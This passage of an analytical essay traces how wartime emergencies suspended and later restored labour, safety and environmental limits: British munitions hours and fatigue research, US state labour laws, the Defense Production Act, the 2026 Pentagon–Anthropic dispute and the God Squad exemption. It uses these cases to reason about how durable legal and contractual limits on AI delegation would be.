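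Five of the eight states used permits of some kind, while Ohio, Oregon and Utah changed the rule for everyone at once. Wrabetz had assured an audience of his colleagues, whose work he was describing, that the states had granted modifications only to individual establishments and for limited times. The changes in those three states fit poorly with that assurance, though he had just been discussing hours and days of rest and may not have had these other rules in mind.

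States treated similar rules quite differently. Ohio raised its limit on the weight a woman could lift by ten pounds, Oregon removed its limit, and Utah kept its limit of 30 pounds. Ohio also opened gas and electric meter reading to women without requiring a permit, while Pennsylvania required that a woman be over 25 and that the labour department approve the application.

Much of this was civilian work. Ohio lifted its bans on women working as taxi drivers and freight handlers and in bowling alleys and shoe-shining parlours. Women who took some of these jobs may have freed men for the armed forces or the arms factories, but it is hard to see a shoe-shining parlour as essential to the war. The legislature apparently found it easier to shorten the list of banned jobs across the board than to decide which ones mattered to the war.

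Not every change was a loss of protection. Beyer found that male craft unions had sought some of the earlier restrictions to keep women out of their trades. Metal polishers secured New York's 1899 ban on women at polishing wheels, and moulders pushed for the rules on women in foundry core rooms. When Ohio let women drive taxis during the war, it opened a job to them. Pennsylvania's relaxation was more serious for health because it let the labour department permit women over 21 to handle lead compounds, though only after an inspection.

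The bans on women working underground in mines largely stayed in force. Ohio kept mines and quarries among the six occupations it barred to women, and Utah opened only surface work to them.

The states also chose different end dates. Utah's relaxation was to expire on 1 April 1945 or when the governor proclaimed the emergency over, whichever came first, so it could end before the war did. Ohio's lasted for the duration of the war emergency.

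The federal system slowed the widening of exemptions because no single order could release every factory in the country, and each state had its own governor, legislature and reform groups who might refuse. It also made the exemptions harder to track. A British MP could question one minister about them, but an American had to look in dozens of places for the same information. State-law limits on AI delegation would be in a similar position. The 1917 clause covered only federal limits on federal contracts, so a clause like it would not let a President suspend California's rule that a licensed professional must make certain insurance decisions. Congress would have to override the rule, or California would have to relax it.

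By February 1946 the federal government could describe the states' peacetime rules separately from their wartime changes. The Women's Bureau's seven-page *Summary of State labor laws for women* (1946) covered "basic standards, exclusive of temporary wartime modifications".

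## What longer hours did to output, and how limits came back

Munitions workers in Britain commonly worked 75 to 85 hours a week from the start of the war. *Manual Work, Technology, and Industrial Health, 1918–39* reports that by the summer of 1915 their productivity was falling as fatigue built up. That September, David Lloyd George, the Minister of Munitions, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, hours and other matters affecting the workers' health and efficiency. Six of its eleven members were doctors, and the others included factory inspectors and the Labour MP J. R. Clynes.

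The Committee wanted to know which hours would yield the most munitions over months or years. H. M. Vernon, an Oxford physiologist who did much of its measuring, understood that its members did not object in principle to any number of hours if the workers stayed healthy and efficient. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted his report with others in *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917).

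### From opinion to measurement

Some employers told the Committee that 48 hours a week was the most a man could work effectively, while others were just as sure that they could not cut a fifteen-hour day without losing output. The Hospital's *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue* (1917) quotes the Committee's complaint that its expert witnesses, "with hardly an exception", could offer no exact data for or against their views.

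One firm cut the average scheduled week for men on heavy machines from 78½ hours to 65½ by giving them more time off at weekends. In the six months before the change, the men lost so much time that they actually worked an average of 59½ hours a week. In the three months after it, they averaged 60.

According to *Industrial Fatigue and the Productive Body*, a history of this research, physiologists had already settled on measuring fatigue by a fall in output, ignoring how tired workers said they felt. A. F. Stanley Kent, a professor at Bristol, used this measure in experiments for the Home Office. His second report, in September 1916, compared working days of different lengths in plants making war equipment. Andrews and Hobbs report that one group's total output rose by over 5 per cent after its working day was cut by 16½ per cent.

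Another of Kent's groups raised its average rate of output from 262 to 276 when its day fell from twelve hours to ten, and to 316 when the day fell to eight. If these are hourly rates, as they appear to be, the group still made less in a day than before. Its rate rose by about a fifth in all, but needed to rise by half to make up for the cut from twelve hours to eight.

### What Vernon found

Vernon used factory records of hours and output. The workers earned piece rates, so the firms already counted what each one made. He also separated scheduled hours from the hours people actually worked.

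Vernon's fullest series concerned 100 women who turned aluminium fuse bodies on lathes, a job that required close attention and constant standing. Before Christmas 1915 they worked an average of 68.2 hours a week. By the spring they were working 59.7 hours, but they produced 23 per cent more per hour and 8 per cent more per week. Other groups responded differently, as his figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprint show.

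| Group and work | Weekly hours worked, before Christmas and in spring | Change in hourly output | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women turning fuse bodies | 68.2 to 59.7 | +23% | +8% |
| 27 men cutting screw threads by hand, very heavy work | 61.5 to 55.4 | +22% | +10% |
| 9 youths doing similar work on base plugs | 68.3 to 57.0 | +42% | +19% |
| 21 women milling screw threads, light work | 67.4 to 59.3 | +9% | −4% |
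| 17 youths boring fuse caps, light work | 75.6 to 59.4 | +8% | −15% |

The youths boring fuse caps spent most of their time watching a machine. About four times a minute they replaced the cap, which took less than two seconds. Vernon thought they would need to work 70 hours or more a week to reach their maximum output. Longer hours failed to raise output mainly where the worker's own muscles and attention set the pace, which may not be true of AI delegation.

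Longer hours also raised output in some heavier work, at least for a time. When 23 men boring shells went from about 48 hours a week to 60, they kept up nearly the same hourly output for three weeks, so they produced about a quarter more. The comparison ended when material ran short.

Vernon considered whether the women turning fuses had become more skilled, but new and experienced workers had improved at nearly the same rate, and the factory had not changed its tools or materials. He also had something close to a controlled comparison from the previous summer, when 17 of the women worked shorter hours for five weeks while 14 stayed on the usual long ones. By the last three weeks, the women on shorter hours were producing 18 per cent more per hour. When both groups later worked the same long hours, their output was identical.

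The 8 per cent gain needs correcting because Vernon left weeks of under 45 hours out of his average for hours worked, and these rose from 4.1 per cent of all weeks before Christmas to 12.4 per cent in the spring. Whole weeks of absence rose from 2.1 to 5.4 per cent. With all these weeks counted, the women produced about as much in the spring as before Christmas, in roughly a fifth fewer hours. Women on sedentary work also missed more time that season, so the shorter hours probably did not cause the increase in lost time.

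A brief trial could have wrongly suggested that shorter hours did not help. When the factory first cut the scheduled week in late January, hourly output took about a month to improve, and for two weeks total output fell below its pre-Christmas level. A manager under pressure to produce shells might well have restored the long hours before the improvement appeared.

The Committee's most striking result came from a longer series, in which nearly a hundred women went from 66 hours of actual work over seven days to 45 hours over six in about thirteen months. Their output rose by 9 per cent, which meant they were producing about 60 per cent more per hour. The Committee concluded more modestly that, for women on moderately heavy lathe work, a 50-hour week yielded as much as a 66-hour week and considerably more than a 77-hour week.

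It was equally critical of Sunday work. Many employers said that seven days' labour produced only six days' output, though some kept their factories open on Sundays because workers wanted the higher pay. One employer offered Sunday shifts only to people who had attended regularly during the week, so the workers who gave up their day of rest were those who had already worked a full week.

### Pencavel's reanalysis

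Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, returned to these records almost a century later. He treats a worker's effective labour in a week, L, as effort per hour, E, multiplied by hours worked, H:

L = E × H

If effort per hour never changes, 10 per cent more hours means 10 per cent more labour. But fatigue may reduce effort as the week gets longer. In the simplest version, effort per hour is E = a₀ + a₁H, where H is weekly hours and a₁ is negative, so total labour is L = EH = a₀H + a₁H².

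With purely illustrative values of a₀ = 1.5 and a₁ = −0.0125, effort in a 50-hour week is 0.875 and effective labour is 43.75. At 60 hours, effort falls to 0.75 and effective labour rises to 45, so a week that is a fifth longer adds less than 3 per cent to the work done. At 70 hours, effort falls to 0.625 and effective labour is back to 43.75, the same as at 50 hours.

Pencavel's main sample has 122 weekly observations on four groups: 100 women turning fuse bodies, 40 women on lighter work, 56 men on heavy work and 15 youths on light work. Their average weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5. He found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week.

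Weeks that included Sunday work produced about 10 per cent less than weeks with the same total hours but no Sunday work. Pencavel also says that 48 hours over six days yielded slightly more than 70 hours over seven, but he appears to have combined his estimate of the Sunday effect with a curve he fitted without that effect. If the output of both weeks is calculated from the same equation, the 70-hour week produces about a tenth more than the 48-hour week, for 46 per cent more hours.

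The same equation predicts about 5 per cent less output from a 50-hour week without Sunday work than from a 66-hour week with it, which is close to the Committee's conclusion. At 45 hours it predicts a fall of about 15 per cent, but output rose by 9 per cent. One possible reason is that the women were slowly recovering from months of overwork. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) uses munitions data to examine this kind of delayed effect, in which a long week leaves too little time to recover and harms later work. The women may also have become better at the job over the thirteen months.

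Two smaller samples show that the 49-hour threshold was not universal. Among 43 women doing some of the hardest work in shell-making, output rose in proportion to hours across the whole range, although most of them worked fewer than 49. In another 77 observations, each covering one hour of a shift, hourly output rose for the first few hours and then declined. It never fell to zero, so a shorter shift would still have reduced that day's output.

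Pencavel acknowledges weaknesses in the data. The samples are so small that they may look "almost anecdotal" to economists used to thousands of observations. Patriotic effort may have hidden fatigue that would appear in peacetime. The records also cover only people who were well enough to work, so they probably understate the harm from long hours. Vernon had similarly written that his figures described the workers strong enough to last, and that the best hours for peacetime would be considerably shorter.

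The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that output always rises in proportion to hours worked, but it is much weaker on exactly where the gains stop.

### The order of September 1916

The Committee asked for limits before it had most of this evidence. In November 1915 it recommended a weekly day of rest for everyone. In January 1916 it said that women should stop working more than 60 hours a week as soon as practicable, and that men should average no more than 65 to 67. That month Parliament gave the Ministry of Munitions power to set women's hours in many munitions works.

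Pressure was also growing in Parliament. In March, a speaker in the Lords, drawing on his own experience of wartime production, said that "the output is actually diminished by overstrain" (Hansard (1916)). On 5 July Christopher Addison, answering for the Ministry, announced a decision to bring women and young persons in government-controlled munitions works generally within the peacetime limit of 60 hours. He warned that shortages of labour and housing often made three eight-hour shifts impracticable (Hansard (1916)).

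The committee that wrote the new rules included the Home Office, the Admiralty, the welfare section of the Ministry of Munitions and various supply departments, which obtained goods for the war. The Home Office issued the order on 9 September 1916, after what Andrews and Hobbs call "prolonged criticism by all the supply departments". Andrews and Hobbs do not record the arguments, but departments that had to deliver goods on time had an obvious reason to resist, because shorter hours might raise output eventually, but Vernon's fuse workers had produced less for the first two weeks.

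The order gave firms three options:

- Three shifts a day, none longer than ten hours, with a weekly rest day.
- Two shifts a day, with no more than six shifts and 60 hours a week for each worker.
- A rearranged single day of up to twelve hours, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., with a maximum of 60 hours a week.

Women repairing naval ships could work 65 hours in a special emergency. From 1 October any other extension needed a special order, which the Home Office would consider only for exceptional and urgent work. Two days later it amended its overtime rules to require that an exemption be possible "without detriment to the national interest". The national interest, which had been the reason for widening the exemptions in June 1915, was now also a reason to refuse one.

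Most firms seem to have complied. In 1917 inspectors surveyed 177 munitions plants in south-eastern England and found only five where people worked more than 60 hours a week. In 78 plants they worked 55 or fewer. That November, a Ministry official put women's average at 52 to 54 hours a week, plus one to four hours of overtime. By 1918 the Chief Inspector of Factories reported that no women or young persons were working beyond the ordinary weekly limit, so the limit had returned before the war ended.

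Men still had no legal maximum. The Ministry's policy was to try to avoid overtime for them, and in January 1918 it said that little excessive overtime remained, though it was still dealing with some cases (Hansard (1918)). By 1917 the Committee had decided that 60 hours was probably too long for many women and that some could work 50 to 55 without loss of output. The government did not turn that advice into law during the war.

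### Why the limit returned

The best explanation for the return of limits is that longer hours had stopped raising output and the government had begun to measure the results. The Home Office had struggled to restrain hours on its own. The Ministry of Munitions was the department most interested in output, and once it had reason to believe that very long weeks wasted labour, it had its own motive to enforce the limits.

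The prewar ban on women's night work in factories did not return during the war. The Committee disliked night work but considered it unavoidable. *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue in British Munition Factories* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1917) reports the Committee's finding that people who alternated between day and night shifts produced about as much at night as by day. The rule that came back was therefore the one whose suspension had become unproductive, while the government kept allowing women to work at night because it still needed the output.

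This explanation is incomplete. Addison's decision covered young persons generally, including those on light machine work, for whom Vernon had found that longer hours did raise output, so concern for their health or the convenience of a single rule must also have mattered. Vernon's report appeared in August 1916, after Addison had announced the decision, and the Committee's further statistics on hours and Sunday work reached the Commons only in July 1917 (Hansard (1917)). The early measurements may have helped to overcome the supply departments' objections, but the decision to return to 60 hours was at first based on less systematic evidence.

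Union pressure explains less of why limits returned. The Munitions of War Act 1915 had weakened the unions by banning strikes and union restrictions on output in munitions works. Union officials told the Committee that men needed more rest, and some asked for Sundays off. But many workers valued the extra pay, and in 1917 the Ministry said women objected to ending overtime altogether because they would earn less.

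Labour supply mattered more, because with more workers a factory could shorten each person's week without closing its machines. By July 1918 Britain had about 1.66 million more women in paid work than in July 1914. Where workers were scarce, hours were harder to cut. Some large munitions works moved from eight-hour shifts back to twelve-hour ones in 1916, although the Committee had said that January that it knew of no employer who wanted to return to longer hours after trying shorter ones. A bigger workforce made the 60-hour limit easier to meet, but it does not explain why the same women produced more per hour when their week became shorter.

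The government issued the September order more than two years after the war began and a full year after the Committee was appointed. The idea that shorter hours could maintain output was older than the war. In 1893 William Mather had cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 and judged the change a success, and the government had then shortened hours at its own arsenal in Woolwich. Pencavel cites the economist John Hicks, who thought that most employers had probably never considered that they could shorten hours and maintain output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment of Women and Juveniles in Great Britain During the War* (1917) reports that some munitions firms discovered this only when their working day was shortened by chance.

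Firms also had reasons not to try shorter hours. The Committee said that competition made it difficult for one employer to act alone, and recommended that restrictions apply to all controlled works. A firm that cut its hours risked losing output at first, and perhaps workers who wanted overtime pay, before it knew whether the change had worked.

*Industrial Fatigue and the Productive Body* recounts that by 1918 the government had turned the temporary Committee into a permanent Industrial Fatigue Research Board. The Board's successor was still working when the Second World War began. In April 1940 Sir John Anderson, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that ministers had "prominently in mind" the mistake of seeking more output through excessive hours (Hansard (1940)), but within two months they were relaxing the limits on hours again. In December 1941, after a parliamentary committee had reported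 on the subject, Harold Macmillan announced that the state's shell-filling factories had dropped their Saturday afternoon and Sunday morning shifts (Hansard (1941)).

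## Powers to direct industry, from munitions works to AI companies

The British government took control of munitions factories under laws separate from the Factory Acts. In March 1915, Defence of the Realm Regulation 8A let the Admiralty and the Army Council direct the work of any factory. The Home Secretary gained the power to exempt factories doing work in the national interest from those Acts eleven weeks later. Directions under Regulation 8A had to aim at making the factory "as useful as possible for the production of war material", according to The London Gazette of 26 March 1915. The owner, the directors and every employee had to obey, and disobedience was an offence that could lead to a court-martial.

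The regulation did not mention working hours or safety law, so a firm under direction still needed an exemption order to work longer hours. But such a firm had a better excuse for breaking the limits than one acting on its own, and the Leeds magistrate had let off firms with weaker excuses.

Parliament gave these firms one explicit form of relief. An amending Act of the same month allowed a firm that broke a contract to defend itself by showing that a government requirement had prevented it from performing. A factory required to switch from bicycles to shell cases could break its contracts with bicycle customers without paying damages, but it had no new defence against a factory inspector.

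The Munitions of War Act of July 1915 went further. It let the Minister of Munitions declare a factory a "controlled establishment", after which the state took any profit more than a fifth above the pre-war level and changes in pay needed his consent. Other employers could not hire a munitions worker for six weeks after he left a job, unless he had a certificate from his old employer or a tribunal. The Act also suspended any rule or custom "not having the force of law" that restricted production, including union customs such as reserving certain machines for skilled men, with a promise to restore them later.

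That wording did not affect the Factory Acts, so when the government controlled a factory, it could use that control to remove only the limits that workers and employers had agreed on. AI companies likewise set some limits on delegation in their contracts, and legislatures set others by law.

### The Silvertown explosion

On 19 January 1917 about 50 tons of TNT exploded at the Brunner Mond chemical works in Silvertown, in east London, and killed 73 people. The works had made soda before the war. In 1915 the government wanted to use its idle buildings to purify TNT, which was more dangerous than making it. Houses surrounded the works and the company opposed the plan, but purification began that September.

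The government therefore seems to have secured dangerous production despite the owner's safety objections. It is less clear whether officials issued a formal direction or the company gave way under pressure. F. A. Freeth, a chemist at Brunner Mond, later recalled monthly letters warning the works that the plant would explode sooner or later, and a reply that the TNT was worth the risk. His recollection doesn't establish whether that reply came from the ministry or the company's managers. The official inquiry criticised the choice of site but also blamed the company for careless storage and handling.

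In 1910 the government exempted TNT from the Explosives Act 1875, because the substance seemed too stable to need the Act's controls on manufacture and storage. Those controls might otherwise have kept TNT out of Silvertown. Because of this peacetime exemption, the government could use the site by putting pressure on the company, without suspending the Act.

### The Defense Production Act

The main American power to direct industry dates from the Korean War. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Agencies do this by giving an order a priority rating. A supplier must fill a rated order before lower-rated or unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.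 If a cloud company had promised the same computing capacity to a hospital chain and to the Army, and only the Army's order was rated, the hospitals would have to wait. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without considerable disruption to civilian supply.

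The Act defines national defence to include military production, energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have applied it widely. The Congressional Research Service lists its use for vaccines and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy under President Biden, and minerals and natural gas under President Trump. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. Later that month Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported funding for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

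Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under both parties. The complaint is fair about the subsidies, which come under Title III of the Act. But subsidies do not compel anyone, so the pipeline and refinery money is weak evidence of how far a President could stretch the power to give orders.

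A defence law of December 2025 extended the Act's expiry date from January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A Senate Appropriations Committee draft (2026) of a stopgap funding law included another extension of the Act and extended other programmes to 11 December. The stopgap became law on 2 September, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). The administration was still announcing new projects under the Act in October, so the Act appears to be in force until 11 December 2026, when Congress would have to renew it again. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, by the count of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse in October and November 2025.

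### Section 707 and the meatpackers

Section 707 of the Act can make an order work much like an exemption. The section protects a company from "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It remains in force when most of the Act lapses.

Suppose the government ordered an electricity grid company to keep power flowing to an arms factory during a series of cyberattacks, and the company let AI make shutdown decisions that the law reserved for its human operators. If the regulator fined it, the company could argue that the breach resulted from the order, even though nobody had suspended the rule. The company would have to show that it could not have obeyed both the order and the rule. Since section 707 mentions only damages and penalties, the regulator might still get a court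 order requiring the company to return those decisions to its operators.

Courts have read section 707's protection generously in disputes over late deliveries. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because its suppliers were putting military work first, often at the government's informal request. In 1976 a federal appeals court set aside a verdict of about $24.5 million against the company and held that the protection could cover delays caused by informal requests as well as formal orders. The Supreme Court took a narrower view in 1996, when makers of the herbicide Agent Orange sought repayment from the government for the cost of settling veterans' claims. It held that section 707 gives immunity from liability but no right to repayment.

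The meatpacking industry tried to use the Act to protect itself during the pandemic. On 28 April 2020, with the virus spreading through slaughterhouses, President Trump signed an executive order that declared meat and poultry critical under the Act. It gave the Secretary of Agriculture the power to order plants to stay open, and told him to act consistently with federal health guidance. News reports widely described the executive order as itself requiring the plants to stay open, which it did not. The Department of Labor added that it would consider supporting employers in court if they had tried in good faith to follow the health guidance.

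Families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods in Iowa and Texas. Tyson argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had kept its plants running under federal direction, and it planned to raise the Defense Production Act as a defence there. Two appeals courts rejected that argument. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the Eighth Circuit noted that the infections in the Iowa case came before the executive order, and it found that general federal statements about critical industries did not make Tyson the government's agent. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), the Fifth Circuit held that the government had at most strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open and had never required it to.

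Both courts sent the cases back to state court, so neither decided whether section 707 would have protected a company that had received an actual order. The executive order did help at least one employer. A week after Trump signed it, a federal judge dismissed a suit over working conditions at a Smithfield plant in Missouri and left the matter to federal regulators, partly because of the role the order gave them. But the Tyson rulings make it harder for a company that breaks a rule to cite a President's general wishes and claim the protection of an order it never received.

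### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against a contractual limit on AI delegation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024 under a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

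In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

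The department's position was that it would obey the law, but that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers who mostly favour Anthropic's side, concede in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that this argument has substance. Congress, the courts and the chain of command are supposed to hold the armed forces to account, and a software company is not part of that system.

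Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defence work. It might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats on the day of the meeting. They were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

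Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, a senior department official was still sending it draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

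OpenAI, a rival AI company, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Lee and his co-authors ask whether the government objected to the limits themselves or to a supplier's insistence on controlling them. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater."

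### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The results so far conflict in practice, though the courts applied different definitions.

| Law | Definition of the risk | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the military code | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | District court in California set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 |
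| Supply chain security law of 2018 | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function | Appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The district court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The department had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The court also treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked.

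The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The court's September ruling held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

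Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

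### Could the Act compel a changed product?

Neither court decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions, because the government never invoked the Act. The answer would depend largely on what the government ordered.

The government might have ordered Anthropic to supply the same model without the two contract terms. It has a reasonable case. Title I covers services as well as goods, and it lets the President allocate them on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, so the department would have received the same software it already had. Anthropic could point to Commerce Department regulations that let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. The two restrictions look like regular terms because Anthropic's military customers had always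 had to accept them, although the company had negotiated away many others. But the government could amend the regulations or rely on the allocation power instead.

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Lee and colleagues distinguish compelling a company to sell its product from compelling it to remove safety features it considers essential. They point out that much of a model's caution comes from training, so removing it produces a different system that behaves less predictably. The Commerce regulations also let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply. Lee and colleagues add two constitutional objections. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the First Amendment might protect a model's trained values as expression.

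The government could respond that Anthropic already made Claude Gov, a version of Claude adapted for national security customers, so special versions were part of its business. It could also cite President Trump's use of the Act in March 2020 to require General Motors, a carmaker, to accept a federal contract for ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to build them, so the order did not test whether the Act can compel an unwilling company to make something new. On balance, the Act gives the government a plausible way to override a supplier's contract terms and a much weaker claim to dictate how the supplier trains a model.

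Limits in legislation are stronger than either. The department demanded all *lawful* uses, so a statute requiring a human to approve lethal force would have bound it whatever its contract with Anthropic allowed. A government that controls the supplier can remove a private limit without suspending any law, as with the union customs of 1915. A company's usage policy is therefore a poor substitute for a statute if a limit on AI delegation is meant to last through a war.

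### War as a source of new controls

Powers to direct industry can also reduce the civilian use of AI. Regulation 8A let the Admiralty and the Army Council restrict work in one factory, or take away its machines, to increase war production in another. The leaving certificates stopped workers from moving freely between jobs. Wartime law introduced both restrictions.

The Second World War brought much broader controls. Britain rationed petrol from September 1939 and abolished the basic ration for private motoring in 1942. The United States stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942 so that factories could produce military equipment. The original Defense Production Act also let the government requisition property, set prices and wages, and control consumer credit. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let those powers expire in 1953.

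A government could ration chips, data centres and electricity in the same way. If the armed forces took half of a country's computing capacity, civilian companies would have less AI to delegate to, whatever the law allowed. A government worried about cyberattacks might also license the most capable models and let only approved organisations use them. In the United States, a bill before Congress would restrain such measures. The government could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for only one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would also confine priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

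The Anthropic dispute has already led to a restriction of this kind on civilian agencies. After Trump's announcement, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Health and Human Services cut off access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. The ban covered only Anthropic, so the agencies could still use another company's AI for the same tasks.

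Rationing would not necessarily keep humans in charge of decisions either. A health insurer that lost half its computing capacity might send more claims to its doctors. If the army had also called up many of those doctors, the insurer might instead give those claims to a less reliable model that needs less computing power, and ask for an exemption from the rule that a doctor must decide.

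## Who decides that national security requires an exemption

An insurer that asked for such an exemption on security grounds would need an official to make a security finding. The law names the official and sets what he must find for the exemption to apply. The wording matters a lot. Britain's Home Secretary had only to be "satisfied" that an exemption was necessary, whereas another clause might require a fact that an outsider could check. It also matters whether a court can review the finding and who may bring the case.

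Two American environmental laws contain security clauses that nobody had used before 2025. The Trump administration has since used both, for civilian industries.

### The God Squad

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from approving projects that are likely to jeopardise a protected species. Government biologists first write a biological opinion on the project. If they expect jeopardy, they look for an alternative that would let the work go ahead without it. In 1978 Congress created a committee of senior officials that can exempt projects with no such alternative. People call it the God Squad because it can in effect condemn a species to extinction.

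The ordinary procedure is demanding, as the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council explains in its *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026). An applicant goes through a hearing before an administrative law judge. The committee must then find that no reasonable alternative exists and that the project's benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and it must order measures to limit the damage. It had granted only two exemptions before 2026. In 1979 it let a dam go ahead on condition that the builders set up a trust fund for whooping crane habitat. In 1991 a federal land agency asked it to exempt 44 timber sales in Oregon that affected the northern spotted owl. The next year, after three weeks of evidence and further public hearings, the committee exempted 13 of them.

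Most of this process does not apply under section 7(j). The committee "shall grant an exemption for any agency action" if the Secretary of Defense finds it "necessary for reasons of national security". The Act does not define national security, and "shall" gives the committee no discretion once the Secretary makes that finding.

### The Gulf exemption

On 13 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the chairman of the Endangered Species Committee a finding that covered all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), he said that litigation over endangered species threatened to halt production, took staff away from approving permits, and created uncertainty that could discourage long-term investment. He said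 a halt would disrupt military operations and help Iran and Russia.

The Center for Biological Diversity, another environmental group, asked a judge to block the committee's meeting. The Justice Department answered that any delay would jeopardise national security. Judge Rudolph Contreras refused to block it because he was not convinced that he had jurisdiction (Magill, 2026, *Court Allows Endangered Species ‘God Squad’ to Meet Tuesday*). The committee met for seventeen minutes on 31 March and voted unanimously for the exemption.

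The exemption covers existing leases and any new ones issued through 2029. It has no expiry date and applies for as long as the covered activities last, according to the order printed in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026). The biologists' opinion assumed that a lease could run for forty years, so a company that gets one in 2029 might still be using a wartime exemption in the late 2060s.

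An exemption under section 7(j), like one under Regulation 6A in 1915, depends on how important an official considers the work, whoever the customer is, so the oil does not have to go to the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that officials could use the same approach for water supply or fishing.

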